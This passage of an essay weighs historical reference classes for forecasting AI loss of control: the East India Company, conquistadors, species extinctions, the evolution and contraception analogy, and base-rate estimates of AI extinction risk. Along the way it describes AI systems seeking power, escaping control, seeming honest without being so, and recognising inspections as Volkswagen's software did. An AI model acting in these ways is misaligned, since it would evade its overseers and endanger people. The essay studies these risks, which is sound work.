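But the state that had chartered the Company eventually brought it under control. Parliament began to regulate it in 1773, when the Company needed a government loan, placed it under a government board in 1784, and took India from it in 1858. Bengal did lose control, and did not regain it for almost two centuries. Whether this is a warning or a reassurance depends on whether humanity would be in the position of Bengal or of Parliament. Parliament could wait because the Company always depended on it for its charter and loans. The Company's officers were also people with families and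 estates in England, where a court could try them. If people could still cut off an AI's money and electricity, they might be able to regain control of it as Parliament did with the Company, though that took 85 years.

### Humans among the other animals

Miller's broadest precedent is our own species. Humans dominate many stronger animals because humans plan and cooperate better. *The Selfish Machine* recounts that the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the corresponding worry about AI the "gorilla problem". Despite their strength, gorillas now depend on human decisions for their survival.

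Most of the harm that humans do to other animals does not come from malice. The Polynesians who settled New Zealand around 1300 had nothing against the moa, a giant flightless bird. They ate it, and within about two centuries it was gone. This supports one part of the case for alarm, which is that a more capable agent can destroy a less capable one merely by pursuing its own business, and that nobody can reverse the result. (Some writers go further and use extinction rates to put a number on the risk from AI.)

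The settlers were hungry, though, so Pinker's point about evolved ambitions applies here. An academic paper also called *The Selfish Machine* extends it to extraterrestrials. Natural selection is intensely competitive and produces altruism only under particular conditions, so even aliens would plausibly share some of our vices. Optimists think an AI need not share them.

But Miller worries about a machine that seeks power because power helps with its task, and this doesn't require evolved drives. He still needs to show that real systems will pursue their tasks relentlessly enough to seek power, and the cases of moas and gorillas aren't evidence either way.

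Competition between AIs could also produce evolved drives. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), a sceptical essay, explains that pests and germs are so hard to get rid of because the ones that best evade our efforts to kill them are the ones that reproduce. After centuries of trying, humans have eradicated only one of their infectious diseases, smallpox. If AI systems copied themselves freely across the internet while people deleted the ones they caught, the survivors might come to resemble pests. A model that a company trains, tests and copies on its own computers is more like a farm animal.

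### Natural selection and contraception

A separate argument from evolution concerns how a mind gets its goals. Natural selection favoured whatever spread an organism's genes, yet it produced humans, who understand what spreads their genes and still use contraception. If such a strong process could fail to instil its own target, AI training may fail to instil ours. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, the pessimist justifies the comparison by saying that evolution is our only example of an outer optimisation process producing a general intelligence inside it.

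Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an online supplement, *A lot of people want kids*, they respond to the obvious objection that people do want children. They agree, but say that hardly anyone tries to have as many as possible. Men do not compete to donate to sperm banks, for example, which have to pay them. Yudkowsky and Soares then imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other machinery and makes the child immune to every illness. They expect most parents would eventually accept it, which would show that parents care about their children and not about their genes.

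*The Evolution Argument Sucks* disputes that last step. It argues that natural selection favours passing on one's traits, whatever material carries them, so people who have children are at least somewhat aligned with it. The disagreement is partly about how to describe the target. For most of human history, it made no practical difference whether people wanted sex, children or copies of their DNA, because sex led to the other two. Contraception made it possible to have sex without having children. This may be the most useful part of the analogy, because a trained system's behaviour may likewise fit several goals equally well until it gains an option it didn't have in training.

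Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that natural selection and AI training differ too much for the comparison to work. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing of what an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the usual method of training AI, adjusts each of a network's weights according to its effect on the result, which they consider much closer to how a brain learns. They conclude that you do get what you train for in cases like that of a person raised in a culture where everyone regards lending at interest as immoral, who you can be fairly sure will regard it as immoral too.

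Every culture teaches its children not to steal, but some of them steal anyway. An essay on LessWrong, *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy*, suggests one reason: our brains come with fixed rewards, and some of these favour cheating and cruelty whatever our parents teach us. AI developers, like breeders, choose the rewards themselves. People turned wolves into dogs by repeatedly choosing the animals that suited them, and many breeds now rarely attack a person unprovoked. This comparison makes AI training look fairly promising. But according to the essay, a superintelligent dog might be friendly and still prefer to replace us with owners who never got tired of playing.

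Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent is very different from natural selection, but they argue in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* that this makes matters worse. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive, and everything evolution built into the brain had to fit into that. Our ancestors did better if they looked like good friends. The genome had no room for a complete guide to faking friendship, so the simpler solution was to build people who really were friends. Gradient descent has room for enormous numbers of patterns and is under less pressure to find the simple solution. It can produce a system that can predict what a friend would say in any situation without being one, just as a sober writer can predict what drunk people will say.

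This reply is coherent, but it changes the argument. The original version was that we should expect training to turn out roughly as evolution did, while the new one is that training lacks the feature that made humans as decent as they are. Human history can't confirm the new version, since it contains no examples of minds made without the bottleneck. Only experiments on trained systems can show whether they learn to care about honesty or merely to look honest. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves advise using biological analogies with care.

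Evolution is also used to argue that AI could improve suddenly. Human abilities grew rapidly once people could pass on knowledge through culture, and some people expect AI to make a similar jump, which they call a "sharp left turn". In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope replies that we know what caused the human jump. Culture let people use a huge amount of learning that evolution had been wasting, and he sees no comparable reserve in AI research. He concludes that the human case is not evidence that AI will make such a jump. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out nearly every argument from a reference class. Pope's argument seems stronger if his explanation is right. Similarly, it would be odd to cite the fall of Tenochtitlan as a precedent for a war without smallpox and not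 allow for that difference. But Pope's explanation needs to be nearly complete, and such explanations are hard to settle, as historians still disagree about why Tenochtitlan fell.

### Counting the failures

Miller lists nine armed forces that turned on the people who hired them, but none that stayed loyal. He omits the Swiss Guard, for example, which has protected popes since 1506 and lost most of its men defending one of them in 1527. His list therefore cannot show how often hired forces turn on their employers. If a hundred rulers hired foreign guards and nine were betrayed, the base rate is 9 percent, but if only ten rulers hired them, it is 90 percent. The length of the list is also weak evidence, because Miller wrote it with extensive help from an AI system, which can keep supplying apt examples for as long as anyone asks.

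Kokotajlo anticipated the objection that he had cherry-picked his cases. He answers that three conquerors from one small corner of Europe within a few decades can hardly be a coincidence. After thinking of Cortés and Pizarro, he guessed that there would be a third, went looking, and found Afonso that same morning. But anyone who searches for successful conquerors will find some. He also denies that the conquistadors failed often and succeeded only a few times, but the historical record contradicts him.

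In 1517 Francisco Hernández de Córdoba landed in Yucatán with about a hundred men. The Maya killed around half of them, and he died of his wounds. Juan Ponce de León tried to found a colony in Florida in 1521 and died after the Calusa attacked it. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had failed to arrest Cortés, marched into Florida in 1528 with some 300 men. Four of them reached Mexico eight years later. Hernando de Soto landed in Florida in 1539 with about 600 men, wandered for three years and died beside the Mississippi without conquering anything. Afonso himself failed to take Aden in 1513.

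Adding the four failures in the Americas to Cortés and Pizarro lowers the success rate from two in two to two in six. That isn't a true base rate, because a proper count would need a rule for which expeditions were attempts at conquest. The failures are still informative in a way that more successes would not have been, because these men had much the same weapons as Cortés and came from the same tradition of conquest, so neither can be the whole explanation. Cortés and Pizarro each found an empire with a ruler they could seize and rivals or subjects who wanted him gone, while Florida had no emperor to seize. If that made the difference, the lesson for AI is as much about how many critical systems a single intruder could capture as about how clever the intruder is.

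Miller's examples include two biological invasions, rabbits in Australia and brown tree snakes in Guam. In 1996 the ecologists Mark Williamson and Alastair Fitter proposed a rule of thumb that about one in ten species released into the wild establishes itself, and about one in ten of those becomes a pest, as the rabbit did. That is about one in a hundred overall. Later counts for vertebrates moving between Europe and North America found success rates closer to half at each step, or about one in four overall. So even when failed and harmless introductions are counted, the estimated share of species that become pests ranges from 1 to 25 percent, depending on which species one includes.

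A low rate is also less comforting when there are many attempts. Settlers brought rabbits to Australia repeatedly from 1788, but the major invasion began only with a shipment that a landowner released in Victoria in 1859. If each of twenty independent attempts has a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 88 percent. Attempts by AI systems to escape control would probably not be independent. People might learn from the early failures, although Australians did not, or the same weakness might let many copies of one model escape at once.

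A single case can refute the claim that something is impossible. Cortés showed that a small force can come to rule opponents without outmatching them in total strength, and the East India Company showed that an organisation with a purely commercial aim can end up governing. Cases can also suggest what to test, such as whether an AI model can recognise an inspection, as Volkswagen's software did.

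## The view that no reference class fits

Whether people expect AI to stay under control can depend on whether they compare it with steam engines or with conquistadors. Some writers think it is a mistake to look for a comparison at all, because losing control of a machine more capable than people would be unlike anything on record. They disagree about what to do instead. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that nobody can offer a probability that governments should act on. Eliezer Yudkowsky concludes that we should work out how such a machine would behave, and he finds the answer alarming.

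### One patient, several base rates

The logician John Venn described the difficulty of choosing a class in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. Suppose that nine out of ten Englishmen who move to Madeira suffer for it, while nine out of ten consumptives who move there benefit. John Smith is an Englishman with consumption. Both statistics can be true, and his doctor can't tell from them which one to follow. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Any event belongs to many classes, the outcome may have a different frequency in each, and we can't determine from the data alone which class is the right one.

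Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher who took probabilities to be frequencies, proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For Smith, that would be consumptive Englishmen in Madeira, if enough of them have gone there and someone kept records. But the rule doesn't settle how many are enough. And if the only figures are for Englishmen in general and consumptives in general, neither class is narrower, because neither contains the other.

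Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that every major account of probability faces the problem, not just those that define probability as frequency. If a probability is just somebody's degree of belief, Smith's doctor can believe whatever he likes as long as he is consistent, and his number is no guide for anyone else. If his belief ought to follow the statistics, someone still has to choose which statistics. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) agrees that redefining probabilities as degrees of belief doesn't help. Hájek's own answer is that Smith has no single probability of recovering. He has one given that he is English, another given that he is consumptive, and so on. This removes the puzzle about which number is the true one, but the doctor must still pick one to act on.

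*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can keep the reference class problem small for someone making predictions about many individuals at once, though they can't solve it for any one individual. An insurer with many customers, for example, can group drivers in several ways and keep the grouping that best predicted last year's claims. Nobody can do this for machine takeovers, because none have happened that could be used to test the groupings.

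### Three ways to justify a number

Narayanan and Kapoor apply this to policy in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They point out that if they announced an 80 percent chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would take it seriously without asking for evidence. A government that restricts what people may do, for example by stopping companies from releasing AI models openly, has to be able to justify the restriction to the people it burdens, whereas a tipster doesn't have to justify his odds on the Kentucky Derby. So a forecaster who supplies the number behind such a policy must be able to explain it too.

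Narayanan and Kapoor know of three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and they argue that none of them works for human extinction by AI. They do not claim that unique events can't have probabilities, though the philosopher John Stuart Mill and the economist John Maynard Keynes were both sceptical that such events could (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019).

Most risk estimates are inductive: they rest on past cases. This works almost perfectly for coin tosses. For car accidents, the estimate might shift by about 20 percent depending on which drivers the insurer counts, which is still accurate enough for selling insurance. Induction works less well for wars and treaties, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it fails altogether for AI. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor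 argue that none of these bears on the main things a forecaster needs to know, which are whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has studied forecasting for decades, disputes such arguments. A Greek exit from the euro looked unique in 2015 because no country had ever left, but Tetlock points out that it also belonged to the class of failed negotiations, the narrower class of countries withdrawing from international agreements, and the still narrower class of forced currency conversions. He thinks even the collapse of the Soviet Union belongs to classes a forecaster can use. Venn considered it a difficulty that an event belongs to several classes, but Tetlock treats each class as a source of information.

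Narayanan and Kapoor answer that extinction by AI is much less like any past event than a Greek exit would have been. I think both the reply and their answer are reasonable, and a lot depends on how far apart the rival reference classes are.

If failed negotiations, withdrawals and currency conversions all gave answers between 10 and 30 percent, a forecaster's choice among them would hardly matter. For AI, one person's reference class gives a risk of nearly zero and another's gives more than half, so an average across classes mostly reflects which ones the forecaster happened to think of.

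The second route is deduction, which can work without past cases if there is a reliable theory. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is an asteroid large enough to cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has recorded such an impact, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from them, because the frequency of impacts falls in a regular way as their energy rises. One can then use physics and data from nuclear tests to calculate the energy needed to throw up enough dust to darken the sky and ruin harvests.

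No model comparable to the asteroid one exists for AI. Some forecasters assume that a machine as capable as a person will need about as much computation as a human brain, and then estimate how much the brain uses. Narayanan and Kapoor consider both steps far shakier than the asteroid model, and neither step deals with loss of control. A reader of their essay pointed out that astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids by assuming that nobody tries to deflect one, but that AI has no such baseline because companies try to make their systems controllable, if only to sell them.

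That leaves subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Forecasters may draw on past cases or theory without being able to say how, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if there are no suitable cases and no good theory, forecasters have nothing to draw on. They add that the estimates in one careful tournament differed by a factor of at least 100.

### The two forecasters

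Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good track record doesn't justify an unexplained estimate of an unprecedented risk, because someone who is excellent at calling elections has not shown any skill at predicting alien landings. They also use a thought experiment to argue that a track record can't be used to tell whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks.

Forecasters F and G each predict many events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1 percent, so G gives 1 percent to an event whose real chance is one in a million. F is the better forecaster by construction. How many predictions would it take to be 95 percent sure that F has the better score?

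One common method, the logarithmic score, is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. F and G differ only on events with a true probability below 1 percent, which make up one event in a hundred. G scores about 0.0025 points worse on those events on average, or about 0.000025 points worse per event across all events. The variation in a single event's score due to luck is over ten thousand times as large. The effect of luck on an average shrinks with the square root of the number of events, so shrinking it ten-thousandfold takes about a hundred million predictions. With the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, Narayanan and Kapoor put the number at around a trillion. They conclude that this kind of exaggeration is "simply empirically undetectable".

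That goes too far. The numbers are so large partly because F and G predict different events. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and around a hundred thousand questions would be enough. If all the questions were about events with a true probability below 1 percent, about a thousand would be enough. Gross exaggeration is even easier to detect. If someone gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1 percent chance and none of them happens, the estimates are suspect, because if they were right, this would happen only about 5 percent of the time.

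But this doesn't help much with AI. Nobody has hundreds of settled questions about events resembling an AI takeover, and being well calibrated about rare floods or bank failures may not carry over. So this part of the argument also depends mainly on the lack of a reference class. Tetlock himself doesn't present tournaments as a way to measure extreme risks. When the risk analyst Nassim Taleb and his colleagues accused researchers in Tetlock's programme of doing so, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) denied it in *False Dichotomy Alert*.

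Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to take up AI forecasting, and there is little evidence that could change their minds. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens, so unsure forecasters have a reason to give higher estimates. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01, 0.1 or 3 percent will get the best expected score by reporting about 1 percent, ten times the middle value. However, 1 percent is the correct probability for a person with those beliefs, so the scoring rule doesn't distort the forecast in this case.

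Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside most of the reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof. This is a political claim, and someone can accept it without thinking that the risk is small. One reader objected that uncertainty weakens the arguments on both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase it.

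### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky shares their premise. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, he rejects both taw's class of failed prophecies and a class, proposed by Robin Hanson, that would predict enormous change. Hanson's class consists of a few occasions when growth suddenly sped up. Animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the population of human hunters every 230,000 years, and that of farmers every 860 years. The industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. Extrapolating from these jumps, Hanson expected the next kind of growth to double the economy every week or two.

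So taw's class implied that nothing much would happen, and Hanson's implied an economic explosion. This game of "reference class tennis" has no agreed way to settle which class is right, and Yudkowsky adds that any outcome will look obvious afterwards. If one AI suddenly outgrows everything else, people will say it was like the origin of life. If the whole economy speeds up, they will say it was like farming, and if nothing happens, they will say it was like the prophecies of Daniel.

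His other complaint is that people use the outside view to end conversations. Stopping at the base rate is sometimes right, as with the student's homework. In one experiment, people who made detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Thinking about the details made the forecasts worse, so there is little reason to listen to a shopper who says that this year will be different.

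Yudkowsky objects to applying this lesson to AI. Hanson had written that people usually defend their inside views by explaining why the current case is exceptional, and that inside views let them show off what they know. By that standard, anyone who brings up a fact about how AI works seems to be making excuses. But the experiments were about shopping and homework, and they don't show that a comparison with the invention of farming is more reliable than an argument about software. Yudkowsky suspects that people often choose the reference class that supports what they already believe, and that calling the result an outside view hides this.

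Hanson found the charge unfair. He said he had spent more time on Yudkowsky's arguments than almost anyone, and Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson didn't usually try to cut discussion short. Hanson thought their real disagreement was about which concepts to trust. Outside views tend to use features that are easy to observe and widely known to be useful, such as growth rates, while inside views use less visible features and longer chains of inference. He wanted Yudkowsky to say what the concepts "intelligence" and "self-improving" leave out, and how well people who relied on those concepts had predicted in the past.

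It is reasonable to ask for a track record. Yudkowsky would rather reason from causes and accept that the resulting predictions will be "weak" and "vague". For example, he predicts that some AI will eventually improve itself very fast, but he doesn't say when. Such predictions are less likely to be wrong than precise ones, but they are harder to check, and there are many chances to make a mistake in a long argument. Still, in at least one famous case, people faced a possible global catastrophe with no record to consult, reasoned from causes and got the right answer.

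### Setting fire to the air

Before July 1945 nobody had set off a nuclear explosion, so there was no base rate for what one might do to the atmosphere. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the worry that the heat of a bomb might make hydrogen in the air and water fuse into helium. This would release more heat and cause more fusion, until the whole atmosphere had burned (Hackaday, *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire*, 2023). Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project, took the idea seriously enough to think Nazi rule preferable to running the risk (quoted in Inside Science, *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*).

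Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski. The fullest surviving account of the calculation is a report that the two wrote with a third physicist, Cloyd Marvin, in August 1946, a year after the first test. It compares how fast the air would gain energy with how fast it would lose it. The air would gain energy as very hot nitrogen nuclei collided and reacted, and lose energy as fast-moving electrons gave off radiation, which escapes because air is transparent to it. The fire can spread only if the air gains energy faster than it loses it.

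Nobody had measured how often nitrogen nuclei react with each other at such temperatures, so the physicists assumed the worst wherever they were unsure, for instance that practically every close collision would cause a reaction. Even so, the energy losses always exceeded the gains. The margin was smallest at around a hundred billion degrees, where the losses were still about 1.6 times the gains. Only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature, and even then another form of energy loss would stop the reaction.

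Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, said in a 1991 interview quoted by undefined314, a user of Physics Forums, that Konopinski's work had "put the question really at rest". But Konopinski and his co-authors had ended their report by recommending further work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. Teller told a colleague in 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with later bombs, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore laboratory redid the analysis and found that neither the air nor the oceans could burn in this way.

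This supports Yudkowsky's view that people can reason about an unprecedented event without a reference class, but it also shows how much they need to know to do so. The forces between nuclei were among the best understood in physics, and the physicists could put an upper limit on what they didn't know by assuming that nearly every collision caused a reaction. No one can yet put a similar limit on the goals or abilities of a very capable AI. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI lacks the kind of theory that makes deduction trustworthy.

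### When the calculation is wrong

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. Its designers at Los Alamos expected it to release the energy of 4 to 8 megatons of TNT, but it released 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The designers knew the relevant physics, but they had treated one ingredient, lithium-7, as practically inert. The fast neutrons in the explosion split it and produced extra fuel, which supplied much of the bomb's energy.

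*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses Castle Bravo to show that experts can get a calculation wrong even when lives depend on it. It distinguishes three ways an argument can fail. The theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated the age of the Earth before anyone knew about radioactivity. The model may leave something out, as it did with Castle Bravo. Or someone may make an arithmetic mistake, as when NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another metric.

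So when a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, it gives only the chance of catastrophe if the argument in the report is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The first product covers the case in which the argument is sound, and the second covers the case in which it isn't. Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The second product is then one in a million, while the first is just under one in a billion. The total risk is about a thousand times the report's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

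Ord and colleagues argue that when a report puts a risk at one in a billion, a mistake in the report probably means that the true risk is higher, not lower, because almost any other value is higher. The same reasoning lowers probabilities that are extremely close to 1 but barely changes moderate ones, where it might turn 10 percent into 10.001 percent.

Some people feared that particle colliders might turn the Earth into an exotic form of matter. One analysis put the chance of this at less than two in a billion for each year that a collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, ran. The argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of containing an error, the whole argument had about a 0.3 percent chance of being flawed, which is over a million times the estimated risk. The argument did turn out to be flawed, because it relied partly on the survival of the Earth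 and the stars without allowing for the fact that nobody would be around to notice if the Earth had not survived. The collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year.

A safety argument can be flawed and still have the right conclusion, and several arguments can support each other. Physicists argued that any black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva would evaporate at once. They added that even if this was wrong, cosmic rays would have made similar black holes in dense stars, and those stars still exist. A disaster would require both arguments to fail. But even several arguments together don't justify unlimited confidence. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who helped write the black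 hole analysis, spoke in a talk of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance that physicists have misunderstood something is far greater than that.

The formula needs a figure for how often arguments are flawed, and Ord and colleagues get theirs from a reference class. One study of a biomedical database estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Biomedical papers aren't safety reports, and many flawed papers are never retracted, so this is only a rough guide. But even when an event has no precedent, the argument about its risk may be of a familiar kind, whose failures people can count.

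We have no such record for the other unknown, the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Suppose someone argues that AI will never seek power and that the risk is therefore one in a million. If that argument has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and the risk would then be 5 percent, the overall risk is about 0.5 percent. If the risk would instead be 0.1 percent, the overall risk falls to about 0.01 percent. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, this number can't come from any model, because it is the risk when the model is wrong.

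## The view that reference classes give rough but usable probabilities

Some forecasters grant that no reference class fits AI well, but think that several poor fits are better than none. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff collected dozens of base rates that might bear on superhuman AI. He finds the complaint about reference class tennis informative but "not all that damning", because some classes are more plausible than others and the spread of their estimates suggests a reasonable range. Listing the classes also shows which ones a person has to rely on to reach a very high or very low figure. He wants forecasters to start with these base rates and then adjust them, so Yudkowsky's complaint about people who use the outside view to end a conversation doesn't apply to him.

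Many of these classes contain no case of the outcome in question, so the first difficulty is to estimate its probability from zero occurrences.

### What zero in n trials permits

Suppose n inventions each had some chance of ending humanity, and none did. The oldest way to estimate the risk from the next one is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace used to calculate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow.

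We can derive it without calculus. We throw a ball at random onto a line from 0 to 1 and let its position be the unknown chance of disaster, so that every value is equally likely at the outset. For each trial, we throw another ball and count a disaster if it lands to the left of the first. If the first ball is at 0.3, this happens 30 percent of the time. After n trials without a disaster, the first ball is the leftmost of n + 1 balls, so the next ball is a disaster only if it lands to the left of them all. The next ball is equally likely to take any of the n + 2 places in the order, so the chance of a disaster is 1/(n + 2).

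Laplace's rule gives the same answer as adding two trials to the record, one of which ended in disaster, and taking the observed frequency. The statistician Harold Jeffreys preferred a prior that puts more weight on chances close to 0 or 1, in proportion to 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the chance of disaster. With this prior, the estimate after n harmless trials is 0.5/(n + 1), which is the same as adding one trial that counts as half a disaster.

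A third formula, the "rule of three", needs no prior. If the chance of disaster is p in each trial, the probability of n harmless trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If p were any higher, a run of n harmless trials would have less than a 5 percent chance of occurring. The rule therefore gives an upper limit on p rather than an estimate of it.

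Freitas-Groff's lowest figure for the chance that a threatening invention causes human extinction is 0.61 percent. He used the Jeffreys formula, which gives that figure for about 81 inventions. For the same number of inventions, Laplace's rule gives 1/83, or 1.2 percent, and the rule of three gives 3/81, or 3.7 percent.

These answers differ by a factor of six at most, and the choice of what to count as a trial matters more. Freitas-Groff also sorted the inventions into distinct categories, so that an improved version of an older invention did not count as a new trial, which left nine trials. Using another method, he estimated that about seven past technologies would have struck him as plausible threats at the time.

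| What counts as a trial | n | Jeffreys | Laplace | Upper limit (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each threatening invention | 81 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| Each category of invention | 9 | 5% | 9% | 28% |
| Each plausible threat, by the other method | about 7 | 6% | 11% | 35% |

(The upper limits come from the exact formula, because 3/n is too high when n is small.)

The first and second rows cover the same history, yet the estimates in the second are about eight times as high. The shorter count has some merit, since a slightly stronger explosive is hardly a new test of whether explosives can end the world. But the list of inventions doesn't determine how broadly to group them.

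The choice of prior also matters more than the small gap between Jeffreys and Laplace suggests. When n is zero, both formulas give the first threatening invention a 50 percent chance of causing extinction. Consider someone who initially gives a 50 percent chance that no invention of this kind could cause extinction, and otherwise agrees with Laplace. A clean record of 81 is certain if extinction is impossible, and has a probability of 1/82 if it isn't, so the chance that extinction is possible falls from 1/2 to 1/83. Multiplying this by Laplace's 1/83 gives about 1 in 6,900, or 0.015 percent. The same 81 inventions can therefore support estimates that differ by a factor of about 80, depending on whether the prior allows for extinction being impossible.

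### Freitas-Groff's classes

The history of inventions is one of six classes that Freitas-Groff assembled. He estimated the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction and the share of humanity's resources that it would come to control. These are his figures for the first fifty years. The means are weighted averages that give less weight to measures he found redundant or implausible.

| Class | Extinction: range | Extinction: mean | Control: range | Control: mean |
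|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | 0 to 67% | 6.7% | near 0 to 50% | 6.0% |
| Known extinction threats | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% | | |
| Past inventions | 0.6 to 6.3% | 3.9% | 1.3 to 18% | 14% |
| AI systems to date | 0 to 0.10% | 0.07% | 34 to 69% | 31% |
| Product defects | near 0 to 59% | 2.3% | | |
| Governments and corporations | | | 4.7 to 50% | 20% |

The known threats include asteroids, exploding stars, nuclear war and bioterrorism. The row for inventions under "control" gives the chance that a major invention transforms the world as writing or the Industrial Revolution did. He uses car and meat recalls and withdrawals of unsafe drugs as the cases for product defects. He counts governments and corporations because they are, in a sense, more intelligent than any individual, and he measures their power by things such as spending and assets.

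Different ways of combining the classes put the chance of extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages of about 0.03 to 4 percent. For the share of resources under AI control, the range is 5 to 60 percent, with averages of about 16 to 26 percent. Freitas-Groff regards the gap between the extinction and control estimates as the most distinctive result. But his definition of control includes cases where an AI runs much of the economy exactly as people want. He expects existential risk to lie between the two ranges, since it includes a permanent loss of power that people survive.

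The estimates of 0.03 and 4 percent differ about a hundredfold because the first is a geometric mean and the second an arithmetic mean. If one class gives 10 percent and another gives 0.001 percent, the arithmetic mean is about 5 percent, while the geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 0.1 percent. Forecasters often use a geometric mean to combine several people's opinions because a single high guess affects it less. But someone who thinks that each class has some chance of being the right guide should use the arithmetic mean, which follows from the same law of total probability that Ord and colleagues apply to flawed arguments. This reasoning favours the 4 percent figure, which comes mostly from the classes of species, inventions and defects.

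The species class gets the most weight, and its base rate depends heavily on which species count as relevant newcomers. About half of the species of very large animals died out after humans arrived, so the rate is 50 percent if humans are the only relevant newcomer. But there are eight species of great ape, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, the other seven have driven nothing to extinction. The rate falls to about 6 percent when averaged over all eight, and to about 0.1 percent over some 450 species of primate. Those who worry about AI would say that a chimpanzee is not a fair test of what superior intelligence can do. A sceptic could answer that we treat humans as the whole class only because we already know what they did.

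Humans also took thousands of years to cause these extinctions, so Freitas-Groff had to decide how much of that an AI could repeat in fifty years. He gave half the weight to AI moving at the speed of a biological species, which makes the human-based figures zero, and half to AI doing the equivalent of all that human thinking within the fifty years.

He is open about such choices, calling the work a "rough, non-academic exercise" and his lists of threatening and major inventions "subjectively defined". He counted an invention as threatening if he could construct a story in which it led to something like extinction. He also used his own judgement to decide which cases to include, how to weight them and what sort of product defect resembles a catastrophe. He thinks the class of AI systems to date provides hardly any evidence about extinction, because so few incidents have killed anyone, and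 none of the statistical curves he tried fitted the data.

There also seem to be two arithmetic errors. The mean for AI's share of the economy is given as 31 percent, which is impossible because it is below the lowest value in the range. The highest fifty-year chance of AI killing everyone is given as 0.10 percent, but that is the ten-year figure, and the fifty-year one should be about 0.5 percent. Correcting these errors wouldn't change the overall conclusions much, because the ranges are so wide.

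Freitas-Groff draws two conclusions even from a range as wide as 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The risk is high enough that concern about it doesn't depend solely on the enormous stakes, and most of the classes don't support the view that doom is more likely than not. He also suggests treating arguments about AI itself as evidence that multiplies the odds. Someone who begins at 4 percent and ends at 50 percent must think the evidence is 24 times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. Someone who begins at 0.03 percent and also ends at 50 percent must think it is more than 3,000 times as likely. Working out these figures makes it harder to move from a suggestive argument to near certainty without noticing how strong the argument would have to be, though it doesn't settle who is right.

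### Choosing the first probability

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, treated trials more carefully in a 2021 report on what he called semi-informative priors. He was estimating when AGI would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous, but he faced the same difficulty of estimating a probability from zero occurrences, since people had been trying to build AGI since 1956 without success.

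Laplace's rule gives absurd results at the start of such a record. If each year is a trial, the rule would have given researchers in 1956 a 50 percent chance of success in the first year and a 91 percent chance within ten. If each month is a trial, the chance within ten years rises to 99 percent. The forecast depends on the length chosen for a trial, which has nothing to do with how hard the problem is.

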